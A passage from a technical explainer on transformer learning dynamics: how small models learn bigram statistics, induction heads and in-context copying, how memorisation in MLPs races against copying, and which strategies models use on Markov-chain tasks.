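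The second explanation would mean that stored statistics hinder copying, but the experiment cannot distinguish it from the first. Drawing each trigger's outputs from a different character's bigram distribution could separate the two. The outputs would be no more diverse than before, but the feed-forward layer would predict them badly.

### A late conflict, and a more realistic model

Later in the joint run, the probe results for the output and feed-forward matrices got slightly worse. Bietti and colleagues suggest that once the induction head works, the feed-forward matrix starts to use the head's output, which is now part of its input. With random triggers, this could help determine whether the model predicts the copied token or follows the stored bigrams, though a linear matrix can only partly do this.

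If that is right, the worse scores do not mean worse predictions, because the probes compare the matrices with the hand-built solution and training may have found a better one. The division of labour would also be clearest midway through training and blur afterwards.

The paper's appendix describes an experiment with a model closer to ordinary practice. The model had a nonlinear MLP in place of the linear feed-forward matrix, it normalised the vectors entering each layer, and training changed all the weights, including the embeddings. The loss, the in-context accuracy and the recall probes developed much as before. This is good evidence that the order of learning does not depend on freezing weights, but weaker evidence about where the bigrams are stored, because trainable embeddings also allow the model to store them in the direct path.

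### A generic token that competes with copying

In the bigram task, the stored statistics give the correct prediction after ordinary characters, and copying gives it after triggers. In natural language, both predictions are often plausible at once. "John gave a book to" can continue with "the", which is common after "to" in any text, or with "Mary", if the text has mentioned Mary. In work presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Chen and colleagues built this competition into the task.

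In *noisy in-context recall*, the vocabulary has the 65 characters plus one generic token τ. The same character q is the trigger in every sequence. Each sequence has its own correct output ȳ, drawn uniformly from the 65 characters. The token after q is ȳ with probability 1 − α and τ with probability α. The last of the 256 tokens is always q, and the model has to predict the next token. In the main experiments α is 0.5, so a sequence with trigger "h" and output "b" contains "h b" and "h τ" about equally often.

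Uniform guessing over 66 tokens gives a loss of ln 66, or 4.19 nats. A model that uses only the overall frequencies gives τ a probability of 0.5 and each character 0.5/65, for a loss of 2.78. A model that also copies ȳ from the context splits its probability equally between τ and ȳ, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Copying therefore reduces the loss more than learning the generic token does (2.1 nats against 1.4).

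The two-layer model still learned the generic token, τ, first. Chen and colleagues gave it an MLP after each attention layer and kept the embeddings frozen. Within about five training steps, or roughly 2,500 sequences, it predicted τ almost every time. The induction head formed more slowly, and the share of τ predictions settled near one half.

They then tested trained models on sequences without noise. The full model still gave the generic token τ a probability of about 0.5. Removing the second MLP, without retraining, raised the probability of the correct token to about 0.98. The attention layers had evidently learned an almost clean copying circuit, and the MLP had been raising the probability of τ.

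The second MLP also favoured τ when its only input was the trigger's embedding, so it did not need the induction head's output. But it favoured τ for every other character as well. Training does not penalise this, because the loss covers only the prediction after a trigger. The layer thus stored something closer to a constant preference for one token than to a table of bigrams, which makes noisy recall a rather easy test of what feed-forward layers can learn early.

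Removing the MLP looks like an improvement because predicting the generic token τ counts as a mistake on the test, but it does not make the model better in general. On the noisy data the model was trained on, τ is the right answer half the time. If the reduced model still gave ȳ a probability of 0.98 there, its loss would be at least 2.0 nats, compared with 0.69 for the best possible model.

### How attention avoids the noise

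An induction head that simply attends to whatever followed the trigger would spend half its attention on τ, which would halve the boost for the correct token. In the trained model, the second head attended to the places where ȳ followed the trigger and avoided those where τ did. Chen and colleagues describe the key-query matrix behind this as the usual match for the trigger with a penalty for the generic token. In the notation of the hand-built model, it is

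$$W_K^2 = w_E(q)\,\big(w_1(q) - c\, w_E(\tau)\big)^\top, \qquad c > 0.$$

A position where ȳ follows q contains $w_1(q)$ and gets a score of 1. A position where τ follows q also contains $w_E(\tau)$ and gets a score of 1 − c. The second layer's value matrix had learned the same exception, mapping every character except τ to its own output vector.

Training in two stages shows that noise causes the attention head to avoid τ. A model first trained without noise attended to every token after a trigger. When training continued on noisy data, the same head learned to skip the positions with τ. With five fixed triggers, the key-query matrix matched all five and no other characters, so the basic mechanism also works with more than one trigger.

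Which feed-forward layer held the noise depended on the design:

| First feed-forward layer | Second feed-forward layer | Effect of removing the first | Effect of removing the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | MLP | predicts mostly noise | predicts the correct token (about 0.98) |
| MLP | linear | helps, with the lower test loss | helps |
| linear | MLP | predicts more noise | helps |

In all three designs, removing one feed-forward layer eliminated most of the noise. But when the first layer was an MLP and the second a linear matrix, removing the first worked better. The early association seems to form in feed-forward layers as a group rather than at a fixed place in the network.

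In another experiment, Chen and colleagues split a fixed total number of parameters between MLPs and attention in different ways and trained each model for 100 steps on the plain bigram distribution. Models with smaller MLPs had a higher loss, so their larger attention layers did not make up for the missing feed-forward capacity, at least not that early in training.

### Low-rank truncation

Removing a layer is the extreme case of a more gradual intervention, *low-rank truncation*. Any matrix can be written as a sum of outer products

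$$W = \sigma_1 a_1 b_1^\top + \sigma_2 a_2 b_2^\top + \dots, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0,$$

where the vectors $a_i$ are orthogonal to one another and have length one, and so do the vectors $b_i$. This is the singular value decomposition. Truncation keeps the first r terms and drops the rest, which gives the closest possible matrix of rank r. A fraction ρ states how much to keep: if the maximum rank is 256, ρ = 0.05 keeps 12 terms, and ρ = 0 removes the matrix.

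If an associative memory has orthogonal inputs and outputs and one output per input, each term of its singular value decomposition is a stored pair, and the term's σ is the strength of that pair. If the memory holds "Barack" → "Obama" with strength 5 and "Los" → "Angeles" with strength 1, truncating it to rank one leaves the first pair intact and deletes the second.

*The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) turned this into a method called LASER, for layer-selective rank reduction. It truncates one matrix in one layer of a trained language model, without further training, and searches for the choice that helps most. On the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, truncating a single layer raised accuracy on a set of factual questions from 13.3% to 24.1%. The gains came mainly from the MLPs of later layers. Truncating early MLPs hurt performance, and truncating attention matrices made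 little difference.

Before truncation, the model had mostly given answers such as "the" or "of" to the questions it later got right. Sharma and colleagues also ran the model with only the weak terms that truncation removes. It then produced either common words or wrong answers of the right type, such as a different language when the question asked for someone's mother tongue, so the weak terms hold more than generic statistics. Truncation also made GPT-J's predictions slightly more uncertain, raising its perplexity on its own training data from 4.8 to at most 5.0.

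These results are one reason Chen and colleagues studied the generic token, but the two cases are only loosely similar. A person's mother tongue is usually not in the prompt, so the model has to retrieve it from its weights. Improving such answers shows that truncation can favour specific knowledge over common words, but not that it favours copying over stored statistics.

Generic associations also need not be the weak ones. Suppose 65 characters are each associated with τ with strength 1. Their outer products share an output vector, so they merge into a single term of strength √65, or about 8. Truncation would keep that term ahead of any one-to-one association of strength 1. Truncation removes the generic token only if training has stored it weakly enough, so each case must be tested separately.

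Chen and colleagues tried both interventions on deeper models with a harder task. The trigger appears three times before the end of the sequence. The correct token follows it once, a distractor follows it twice, and the final answer is again noisy. Plain copying would favour the distractor, so the model has to use the counts. Removing the last MLP consistently improved results on clean tests in models with three to seven layers. In models trained with Adam instead of plain gradient descent, truncating the last MLP to 1% of its rank helped those with three and four layers, but the five-layer model failed to train.

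### What the simplifications leave untested

Frozen embeddings matter most when asking where the model stores bigrams. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) list partially frozen weights among the assumptions that separate earlier theory from practice. They trained all the weights of a three-layer model that had no feed-forward layers. Their training data was TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, limited to its 3,000 most frequent words.

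*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* predicts that the output matrix at first grows in proportion to the bigram statistics, weighted by how common each word is. In its experiments, the cosine similarity between the trained and predicted output matrices stayed above 0.998 for 100 passes through the data at a low learning rate. At a rate ten times higher, it was still above 0.7 after 100 passes, when the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35. The output matrix acts directly on the current word, so it serves as the direct path. The model therefore learned bigrams early even though it had no feed-forward layer to store them in. The order of learning looks more robust than where the bigrams are stored, though the study did not measure when copying appears.

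Single-head models don't show what happens when several components can do the same job. In a version of the bigram model with four heads per layer, Bietti and colleagues found that one first-layer head accounted for most of the previous-token attention, while the second-layer heads shared the induction role, so probes that assign one matrix to each role no longer apply. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) studied competition between several copying circuits in attention-only models. They found that the random initial weights determined which circuit won, and that a small change in those weights could change the outcome.

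Character data make the bigram table unusually easy to learn. The 65 characters form only 4,225 possible pairs, and one batch contains about 31 characters per pair. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, and a batch of the same size would miss nearly all of them. The model would still learn common pairs quickly, but it might learn to copy before it learns pairs with rare tokens, where copying is most useful.

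Both studies also kept the context at 256 tokens. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a modified transformer on a minimal copying task and found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length. If the same held for the bigram task, doubling the context to 512 tokens would make copying take four times as long to appear. Bigrams should take no longer to learn, because they depend only on the current token, so the delay between learning bigrams and learning to copy may depend heavily on the chosen context length.

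## Associative recall: how memorisation can delay or prevent copying

In the bigram task, a model can only tell what follows a trigger from the context, because the program draws new outputs for every sequence. In real text, the answer is often available from both the model's weights and the context. A model can complete "the capital of France is" from its weights, or copy the answer from an earlier sentence that named the city. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, trained a small transformer on a task where both methods work, and found that it never learned to copy the answers when it memorised them fast enough.

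### A task with two routes to the answer

The task simplifies one from Chan (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. Before training, a program draws K items, each a random vector of 63 numbers, and gives every item a label of +1 or −1 by coin toss. These K pairs stay the same throughout training. For each sequence the program picks N of them, usually 100, and then shows one of the N items again without its label, which the model has to supply. (In the bigram task, K and N were the numbers of triggers and of vocabulary tokens.)

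The model can recall the label, because the item-label pair never changes, or copy it, because the pair is in the context. Each token contains both an item and its label, so copying needs no previous-token head. One attention layer can match the query to the same item earlier in the context and read the label from that position. Nguyen and Reddy used one such layer followed by a three-layer MLP.

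Separate tests measured the two abilities. The copying test used new items, whose labels the model could find only in the context. The memory test used familiar items but left the query's pair out of the context. With K well below 10,000, the trained model passed the memory test and failed the copying test. The results were reversed with K well above 10,000, with a sharp transition between the two. *An all-transistor physical-learning transformer can be trained to perform in-context learning* (2026) reports a similar transition in a transformer made of transistors, with only four pairs in the context.

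Nguyen and Reddy argue that a larger set of pairs takes longer to memorise, which gives copying time to form. They prefer this to the more obvious explanation that 10,000 pairs are too many for the MLP to store.

### The minimal model

To calculate those times, they replace the transformer with a simpler model. The MLP sees only the query item $x_q$ and produces a logit $z_{\text{MLP}}$. The attention head produces another logit from the items $x_j$ and labels $\ell_j$ in the context:

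$$z_{\text{ATT}} = w\sum_{j=1}^{N} A_j\,\ell_j, \qquad A_j = \frac{e^{\beta\, x_j\cdot x_q}}{\sum_{k} e^{\beta\, x_k\cdot x_q}}.$$

The model adds the two logits and gives the label +1 a probability of $\sigma(z_{\text{MLP}}+z_{\text{ATT}})$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The *attention strength* β corresponds to the strength of the key-query matrix and determines how much more the head attends to items that resemble the query. The *output weight* w corresponds to the strength of the value-output matrix and determines how much the labels the head attends to affect the prediction.

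In high dimensions, the query's dot product is about 1 with its own copy and about 0 with every other item. The copy therefore gets an attention weight of $e^\beta/(e^\beta+N-1)$. With N = 100, this weight is 1% at β = 0 and reaches 99% only at β = 9.2.

While w and β are still small, the average loss is approximately

$$\mathcal{L} \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{MLP}} - \frac{c_1}{N}\Big(e^{\beta}w - \frac{c_2w^2}{2}\Big),$$

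and gradient descent changes the two strengths at the rates

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\big(e^{\beta}-c_2w\big), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{N}\,w\,e^{\beta}.$$

The factor $c_1$ is the MLP's remaining error, measured as the probability it gives to the wrong label, averaged over the K pairs. It starts at one half, when the MLP is guessing, and falls to zero if the MLP memorises every pair. Since $c_1$ multiplies both rates, better memorisation by the MLP slows the growth of copying. The other factor, $c_2$, rises from one half towards one and matters less.

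The attention strength cannot grow while w is zero, so the head has to learn what to output before it learns where to attend. Bietti and colleagues' freezing experiment showed the same order. Once w starts to grow, the two strengths reinforce each other. Learning starts slowly because an untrained head gives the correct item only 1/N of its attention.

Memorisation affects copying at this stage, with little effect in the other direction. The attention term in the loss is of order 1/N, so the MLP learns almost as if the attention head were absent.

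### The race between copying and memorisation

These equations give the time T at which copying arrives. Suppose w starts at zero and β at a small value $\beta_0$. Early on, $c_2w$ is small compared with $e^\beta$, so Nguyen and Reddy drop it. Dividing the first rate by the second then gives $dw/d\beta = 1/w$, and therefore $w=\sqrt{2(\beta-\beta_0)}$. Putting this into the equation for β gives

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\sqrt{2(\beta-\beta_0)}\;e^{\beta}.$$

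The next step is to collect the β terms on one side and integrate from $\beta_0$ to infinity, which stands for a fully formed copying circuit:

$$\int_{\beta_0}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-\beta}}{\sqrt{2(\beta-\beta_0)}}\,d\beta = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-\beta_0} = \frac{1}{N}\int_0^{T}c_1(t)\,dt.$$

Multiplying by 2N gives

$$2\int_0^{T}c_1(t)\,dt = \sqrt{2\pi}\,N\,e^{-\beta_0}.$$

If the MLP learns nothing, $c_1$ stays at one half and the left side equals $T$. The right side is therefore the *copying time*, which is how long the transformer takes to learn copying when the MLP learns nothing. If the MLP does learn, the left side grows more slowly, at a rate proportional to the remaining error. Its final value, $2\int_0^\infty c_1\,dt$, is the *memorisation time*. The transformer learns to copy only if the copying time is shorter than the memorisation time.

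As an example with invented learning speeds, let $N = 100$ and $\beta_0=0$, so that the copying time is 251 units, and let the MLP's error decay exponentially as $c_1=\tfrac12e^{-t/\tau}$. The left side is then $\tau(1-e^{-T/\tau})$, and the memorisation time is $\tau$.

| Decay time τ of the MLP's error | Copying arrives at | MLP's error by then |
|---|---|---|
| no memorisation | 251 | 50% |
| 1000 | about 290 | 37% |
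| 300 | about 540 | 8% |
| 260 | about 870 | 2% |
| 200 | never | – |

With τ = 1000, memorisation increases the time the head takes to learn copying by about 15%, and with τ = 300 it more than doubles that time. With τ = 200, the left side cannot exceed 200, so the MLP removes the error before the head has learned to copy. Long delays occur only in a narrow range of τ just above 251.

The starting value of β determines the outcome in close cases, because the copying time depends on it exponentially. With τ = 250, a model that starts at β = 0.1 learns to copy after about 590 units, while one that starts at β = −0.1 never does.

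The same calculation explains why copying appears suddenly. Training strengthens the circuit throughout, but almost all the visible change comes at the end. Without memorisation, the head gives the correct item only 1.3% of its attention at half the copying time, about 4% at nine tenths of it, and about 22% at 99% of it, where the approximation starts to fail.

### Testing the theory

Nguyen and Reddy tested these predictions on the original transformer, whose MLP also receives the attention head's output. They first measured how the memorisation time depends on $K$ by training the MLP by itself on 500 to 50,000 pairs. The time grew as $K^{0.7}$, so doubling the number of pairs made memorising them take about 1.6 times as long.

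At the threshold between memorising and copying, both take the same time. The copying time is proportional to N, so the threshold number of pairs should grow as $N^{1/0.7}$, or $N^{1.43}$. In transformers trained with different context lengths, the measured exponent was 1.41. This is the strongest evidence for the race, because the 0.7 came from a network with no attention. It is also evidence against a simple capacity limit, since the number of pairs an MLP can store should not depend on how many appear in each context.

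Drawing new pairs at every training step made memorisation impossible, so the copying time could be measured by itself. Over about 100 runs for each context length, the median time to reach 95% accuracy grew linearly with N. Some runs took far longer than the median, as expected from the exponential dependence on the starting value. The growth was also linear in a two-layer transformer.

Of about 250 runs near the threshold, some learned to copy fairly early and others still had not learned after about 450,000 iterations. Few learned in between.

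Nguyen and Reddy also tested training without a clue that helps copying to start. The query is a random one of the 100 items in the context, so if 55 of their labels are +1, the query's label is +1 with a probability of 55%. An untrained head already reads the average label, so this small advantage makes w positive. Putting exactly 50 labels of each kind in every context removed the clue. In theory, w and β can then become negative together, so that the head attends slightly away from the query's copy and reverses the labels it reads. Far fewer runs learned to copy, and many failed even with 31,336 pairs.

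The last prediction relates the losses on the two tests after copying has formed. With a large w, the loss on the copying test is about $e^{-w}$. On the memory test, the context contains no copy of the query, so the head attends to some other item, whose label is wrong half the time. A wrong label gives a loss of about w, so the average loss is about w/2. The memory loss should therefore be minus one half of the logarithm of the copying loss, and the measured losses followed this relation closely. With w = 5, the copying loss is 0.007 and the memory loss is 2.5. Guessing would give a loss of 0.69, so a model that has learned to copy does much worse than guessing on a familiar item missing from its context.

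### Context length in other tasks

The linear growth with N depends on how the task presents each pair. Muşat and colleagues found quadratic growth in a task that put items and labels at separate positions, so their model also needed a previous-token step. At the start of training, each of the two attention layers gives the relevant position only about 1/N of its attention, and the gradient for the match in the second layer shrinks as 1/N². If memorisation in such a task still took time proportional to $K^{0.7}$, the threshold would grow as $N^{2/0.7}$, or about $N^{2.9}$, and doubling the context would multiply it by about 7 instead of 2.7. Muşat and colleagues drew new labels for every sequence, so their experiments cannot test this.

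Repeating the relevant token within the context can shorten the plateau before a model learns. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, analysed a simpler regression task in which the model must find one relevant token. Showing that token B times in the context divided the length of the plateau by about B, because an untrained head then gives it B times as much attention. With natural text, longer contexts can even speed up learning instead of slowing it. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), induction heads formed earlier when contexts were longer, probably because longer contexts contained more repeated bigrams and gave each update more tokens.

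### Slow memorisation and limited capacity

An MLP that is too small to store all K pairs keeps making errors however long it trains. Its $c_1$ never reaches zero, so the memorisation time is infinite and the transformer always learns to copy eventually. An MLP with enough capacity would eventually eliminate the errors, but the transformer may learn to copy first. Both cases produce a threshold in K, so the threshold alone does not show which case applies.

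In Nguyen and Reddy's experiments, the MLP by itself memorised up to 10,000 pairs almost perfectly, and copying took over at about that number. The MLP had enough capacity to memorise the pairs but did so too slowly to prevent copying. A rough estimate also suggests that capacity was sufficient. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) found that transformers trained on random binary sequences stored 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. At that rate, the earlier MLP, with about 300,000 parameters or more, could hold at least 150,000 bits, while 10,000 one-bit labels need only 10,000.

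Varying model size does not separate the two explanations either. Nguyen and colleagues found that larger models stored more and needed fewer presentations of a sequence to memorise it, so under both explanations a larger model should memorise more pairs before copying takes over. A better test changes the speed of memorisation or copying while keeping the architecture fixed. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) did this for circuits that compete on Markov chains.

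Memorisation speed is also related to model capacity. In models trained on arithmetic, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found that memorisation time grew exponentially with the fraction of the model's capacity that the data would fill. A model may therefore become too slow at memorising well before the data exceeds its capacity.

The exponent of 0.7 probably does not hold in general. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) measured when generative models began to memorise their training sets and found that the time grew almost in proportion to the number of examples, with exponents of 1.0 to 1.1. With an exponent of 1, the copying threshold would grow only in proportion to N. The speed of memorisation can also change with training. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the training sequences with new random ones, their models memorised the new set faster than the old,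 and the largest one-layer model learned some sequences after a single presentation. A model with a long history of memorising might therefore memorise its data before it learns to copy, even where a new model would learn to copy first.

Uneven item frequencies favour copying. Nguyen and Reddy's pairs were all equally common, but in language a few items are frequent and most are rare. If an item's frequency falls in inverse proportion to its rank, or more slowly than that, the many rare items the model has not yet memorised account for most of the remaining error. The memorisation time is then infinite, even for a network with plenty of capacity. This agrees with Chan's finding that in-context learning emerges when the data contain many rare classes.

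Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain that finding differently in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*. Their model contains a memory and a copying mechanism, and for each input it uses whichever has the lower expected error. The memory's error on an item falls roughly as ln(n)/n, where n is the number of times the item has appeared. The copying mechanism's error depends on how many irrelevant labels the context contains, and more training does not remove it. The model therefore copies the labels of rare items and recalls those of common ones. Comparing errors for each input explains why one network can use both routes, which an error averaged over all pairs cannot explain. But the model assumes that a copying mechanism exists, whereas the race between memorisation and copying is about whether training builds one at all.

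### Why copying can disappear again

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, first reported that in-context learning can emerge and later give way to in-weights learning, even as the training loss keeps falling. The minimal model reproduces this if training includes a penalty on large attention weights. After copying has formed, the loss is approximately

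$$\mathcal{L}\approx c_3\,e^{-w}+\frac{\lambda w^2}{2},$$

where λ is the strength of the penalty and $c_3$ is another measure of what the MLP has yet to memorise. It starts near 1 and falls towards zero.

With w = 5, the factor $e^{-w}$ now makes the MLP's gradient for memorisation about 150 times smaller. But memorisation doesn't stop, and as $c_3$ falls, copying has less error to remove while its penalty stays the same. The output weight settles where $we^{w}=c_3/\lambda$. For λ = 0.001, this gives w = 5.2 when the MLP has memorised nothing. When $c_3$ has fallen to 0.001, it gives w = 0.57, and the head hardly affects the prediction.

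Without the penalty, w keeps growing and copying persists. In the full transformer, Nguyen and Reddy reproduced the loss of copying by penalising the attention weights more heavily than the MLP weights. Stronger penalties made copying fade sooner, and the strongest prevented it from forming. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) explains the same changes as a trade-off between how well a strategy predicts and how complex it is. It points out that copying-like generalisation also fades in one-layer models that never form induction heads.

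### When memory helps copying

The race account assumes that the memory and the copying circuit use different weights. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where the two share weights. The transformers had two attention layers and no MLP. Each context contained two labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a different image of one of those characters.

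The models first learned to copy the label, then switched to a hybrid strategy in which they used a memorised link between character and label to choose which of the two labels in the context to output. When the correct label was missing from the context, they did little better than chance. The second layer hardly changed during the switch, but the heads in the first layer went from attending to the previous token to attending to the current token.

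Because of this shared layer, the memory could help copying develop. When Singh and colleagues assigned labels at random in every context, so that only copying worked, new models stayed on a long plateau. They learned much faster when given the second layer and output weights of a model that had finished ordinary training. That model had once copied, and its weights might have kept a trace of copying, so Singh and colleagues also took weights from a model trained on data where only the hybrid strategy worked. Weights saved after about 10 to 32 million sequences let a new model learn to copy, but earlier and later ones did not.

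A finished memory had the opposite effect. Models that had fully learned the hybrid strategy did not start copying when training switched to data that allowed both strategies. This result fits a race between separate circuits, but the help from a half-formed memory does not, because separate circuits could only compete with each other. These models had no MLP, so the experiment does not show whether a feed-forward memory can help in the same way.

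### Which stored statistics compete with copying

The race equations suggest that stored statistics compete with copying only where both predict the same token, though none of these studies tests this directly. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, memorisation stopped copying because the MLP could learn exactly the labels that the head would have copied. A table of global bigrams usually cannot predict the tokens that a head would copy.

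If the program in Bietti and colleagues' bigram task draws the outputs uniformly from the 65 characters, no table can give the right output an average probability above 1/65. The error on these tokens stays at 98% or more however long the feed-forward layer trains, so the equivalent of the memorisation time is infinite. A table that makes "b" very unlikely after "h" leaves a slightly larger error than uniform guessing. Such a table could still delay the visible effect of copying, because the head must add more to the logit of "b".

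The table has more influence when the outputs follow the trigger's bigram probabilities. Suppose "e" follows "h" with a probability of 0.6 and the other 64 characters share the rest equally. The table then leaves an average error of 64%. By this rough measure, copying after "h" gets about a third less training signal than with uniform outputs. This could contribute to the less general copying that Bietti and colleagues saw in this case. Some signal remains because the bigrams are random, so the table cannot predict every output.

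Stored bigrams and copying can also make the same prediction on ordinary tokens. If "q u" has already occurred, copying "u" after the next "q" is a good prediction, and early in training this could help an induction head to form. Once the feed-forward layer has learned that "u" follows "q", that part of the training signal for copying disappears. Copying can form without it, as it did when Bietti and colleagues counted only the loss on trigger outputs.

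The more specific a model's memories are, the more they overlap with what copying would predict. Bigram statistics for "Mrs" barely help predict "Dursley", but Nguyen and colleagues note that some commercial language models can recite much of the first Harry Potter book. If a model has memorised the passage, another "Mrs Dursley" provides almost no signal for learning to copy, whereas an invented name in a new story still provides the full signal.

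Chan's experiments support the same inference, since in-context learning emerged more strongly when the meanings of items changed than when they were fixed. However, Singh and colleagues found that copying emerged more slowly when they randomised the labels, because this removed both a competitor and the memory that would have helped to build the shared layer. The inference is therefore safest where the two circuits share few weights.

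## Markov-chain experiments: stored chains against statistics read from context

In Nguyen and Reddy's task, a model either remembers a label or copies it. When predicting text, a model can also use the context to work out what kind of text it is reading, then recall from memory what usually comes next in that kind of text. Experiments with Markov chains compare this use of memory with copying.

A Markov chain generates a sequence of states in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. A chain with 10 states has a transition matrix of 10 rows, one for each current state, and each row lists the probabilities of the 10 possible next states. Before training, a program draws K such matrices at random and keeps them fixed. For each training sequence, the program picks one of the K chains and generates the sequence from it. The states are the tokens, and the sequence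 has no label identifying its chain.

A table of global bigram statistics is nearly useless here because it averages over all the chains. Transition probabilities typically differ from the uniform value of 0.1 by about 0.09 in a single chain, but by only about 0.009 in the average of 100 chains. The loss with such a table is therefore close to the 2.30 nats of a uniform guess, whereas a model using the chain's true transition probabilities would reach about 1.93.

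### Four strategies

A model can count what has happened in the context, or use the context to identify a stored chain and recall its transitions. Either way, it can look at single states or at pairs of neighbouring states, which gives four strategies.

Suppose a model has trained on two chains with states A and B. In the repeating chain, A follows A with probability 0.9 and follows B with probability 0.3, so A makes up 75% of a long sequence. In the alternating chain, A follows A with probability 0.1 and follows B with probability 0.9, so A makes up 50%. The context is "A B A B A B A", and the model must predict whether the next state is A.

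| Strategy | Calculation | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| One-token counting | A is 4 of the 7 states: (4 + 1)/(7 + 2) | 0.56 |
| Two-token counting | A followed A in 0 of 3 cases: (0 + 1)/(3 + 2) | 0.20 |
| One-token recall | 4 As and 3 Bs make the alternating chain 61% likely: 0.61 × 0.1 + 0.39 × 0.9 | 0.41 |
| Two-token recall | the pairs make the alternating chain more than 99.9% likely | 0.10 |

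(The counting strategies add one to every count, so that a state the context has not yet shown keeps some probability.)

Papers on this task usually call the counting strategies generalising and the recall strategies memorising, because only counting works on a chain not seen in training. If A followed A half the time in a new chain, the two-token counting estimate would approach 0.5 as the context grew, while two-token recall would settle on one of the stored chains and predict 0.9 or 0.1.

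Two-token counting is a statistical form of in-context copying. An induction head can do it by attending to all the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current state and averaging them, instead of copying a single one.

Recall needs much less context than counting on familiar chains. Identifying one of 128 chains takes 7 bits, while counting has to estimate 90 free probabilities. Gibson and colleagues calculated how well ideal versions of these strategies predict with 128 chains. Two-token recall came close to its best performance after about 100 states, and one-token recall after about 1,000. Two-token counting needed about 10,000 states to become comparable to two-token recall. Training on sequences of a few hundred states therefore rewards a model for memorising the chains if it can.

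### Which strategy appears when

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on 4 to 2,048 chains, with sequences of 512 states. They used two tests to tell the strategies apart. The first was to shuffle the context, which keeps the frequencies of single states but destroys the information in pairs of consecutive states, so it harms only a model that uses pairs. The second, a test for recall, was to give the model a sequence from a new chain and check whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to an equal number of fresh random chains. If a model only counts, its predictions should be no closer to the training chains.

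The models began by counting single tokens. Those trained on few chains then moved on to recalling those chains. With 64 chains or more, predictions on new chains improved suddenly after about 600 training steps, when an induction head formed. The timing of this improvement barely depended on the number of chains.

With 64 chains, two-token recall slowly began to replace two-token counting after about 1,000 steps. Predictions on the training chains kept improving while those on new chains got worse. With 2,048 chains, recall had not noticeably appeared when training ended after about 108,000 steps.

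When the context repeated "0 1 2", a model in the two-token counting phase continued the pattern perfectly. With more training, it switched to the stored chain with the most similar transitions, and its accuracy on the pattern fell to one third.

For an unfamiliar chain, more context can make recall worse because the model settles on one wrong stored chain. A uniform guess has an average loss 0.37 nats higher than the true probabilities, while the transitions of an unrelated chain have a loss 0.90 nats higher. Park and colleagues found that even the nearest stored chain was a worse guess than the average of all stored chains.

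The threshold of 64 chains depended heavily on the design. In a model four times as wide, two-token counting appeared only from 1,024 chains. With two states instead of ten, it almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains. When Park and colleagues replaced the model's relative positional encoding with learned absolute positions, induction heads formed later and the threshold rose to 256. A race between copying and memorisation predicts this rise, which would be hard to explain by the memory's capacity.

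### Transition probabilities in the last MLP

Park and colleagues also looked for the stored chains in the second layer's MLP. Each of its 256 hidden neurons adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. Passing that vector alone through the output layer gives a probability distribution over the 10 states. For each of 100 randomly chosen rows from the training chains' transition matrices, they found the neuron whose distribution was closest.

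The table gives the average KL divergence between each row and its closest neuron, so lower numbers mean a better match. Rows from new chains serve as a control because, with 256 neurons, some will resemble any row by chance.

| Chains in training | Rows from training chains | Rows from new chains |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 64 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 2,048 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

With four chains, the neurons clearly match the training data. Four chains have 40 rows and the model has 256 neurons, so each row could have its own neuron. With 64 chains there are 640 rows, and the training chains' advantage over new chains shrinks to 0.02. The model then seems to combine several neurons for each row, since more neurons are active and reconstructing a row takes more of them.

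Experiments that changed the width of the MLPs also suggest that the MLPs memorise the chains. Two-token counting appeared with only 32 chains when the hidden layers were 16 times narrower, and it never appeared in the 64-chain model when they were four times wider. These results do not show how a model finds the right row for the sequence it is reading.

### Tracing the circuits

Gibson and colleagues answered that question with interventions. Their transformer has two layers, each with one attention head and one MLP, and uses 64-dimensional vectors. Training changes all the weights, including the embeddings, so the results do not depend on the frozen weights of Bietti and colleagues' simplified model. The Markov chains have 10 possible states, and the sequences are up to 256 states long.

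Every component adds its result to the residual stream, so the network can be drawn as a graph in which earlier components feed later ones, here with 23 connections. To measure how much a connection matters, the researchers replaced its vector with the average vector over a batch of 512 sequences and recorded how much the predictions changed. They then cut all but the important connections at once and checked that the remaining circuit still predicted well. A few circuits needed a connection added or removed at this stage.

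One-token counting needed only the first layer. Its attention head averages over the whole sequence, and its MLP turns that average into a prediction. For one-token recall, the two MLPs combine the same average with the current state to retrieve a stored row.

Two-token counting uses both the induction circuit and the MLPs. The second head's queries, keys and values came mainly from the first MLP, and the last MLP turned the head's output into logits. An induction head can work without the first MLP, but a nonlinear layer after the heads is useful because averaging gives the proportion of times each state followed the current one, and the output softmax needs the logarithms of these proportions.

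Two-token recall uses a different circuit:

1. The first attention head writes the previous state into each position, as it does for copying.
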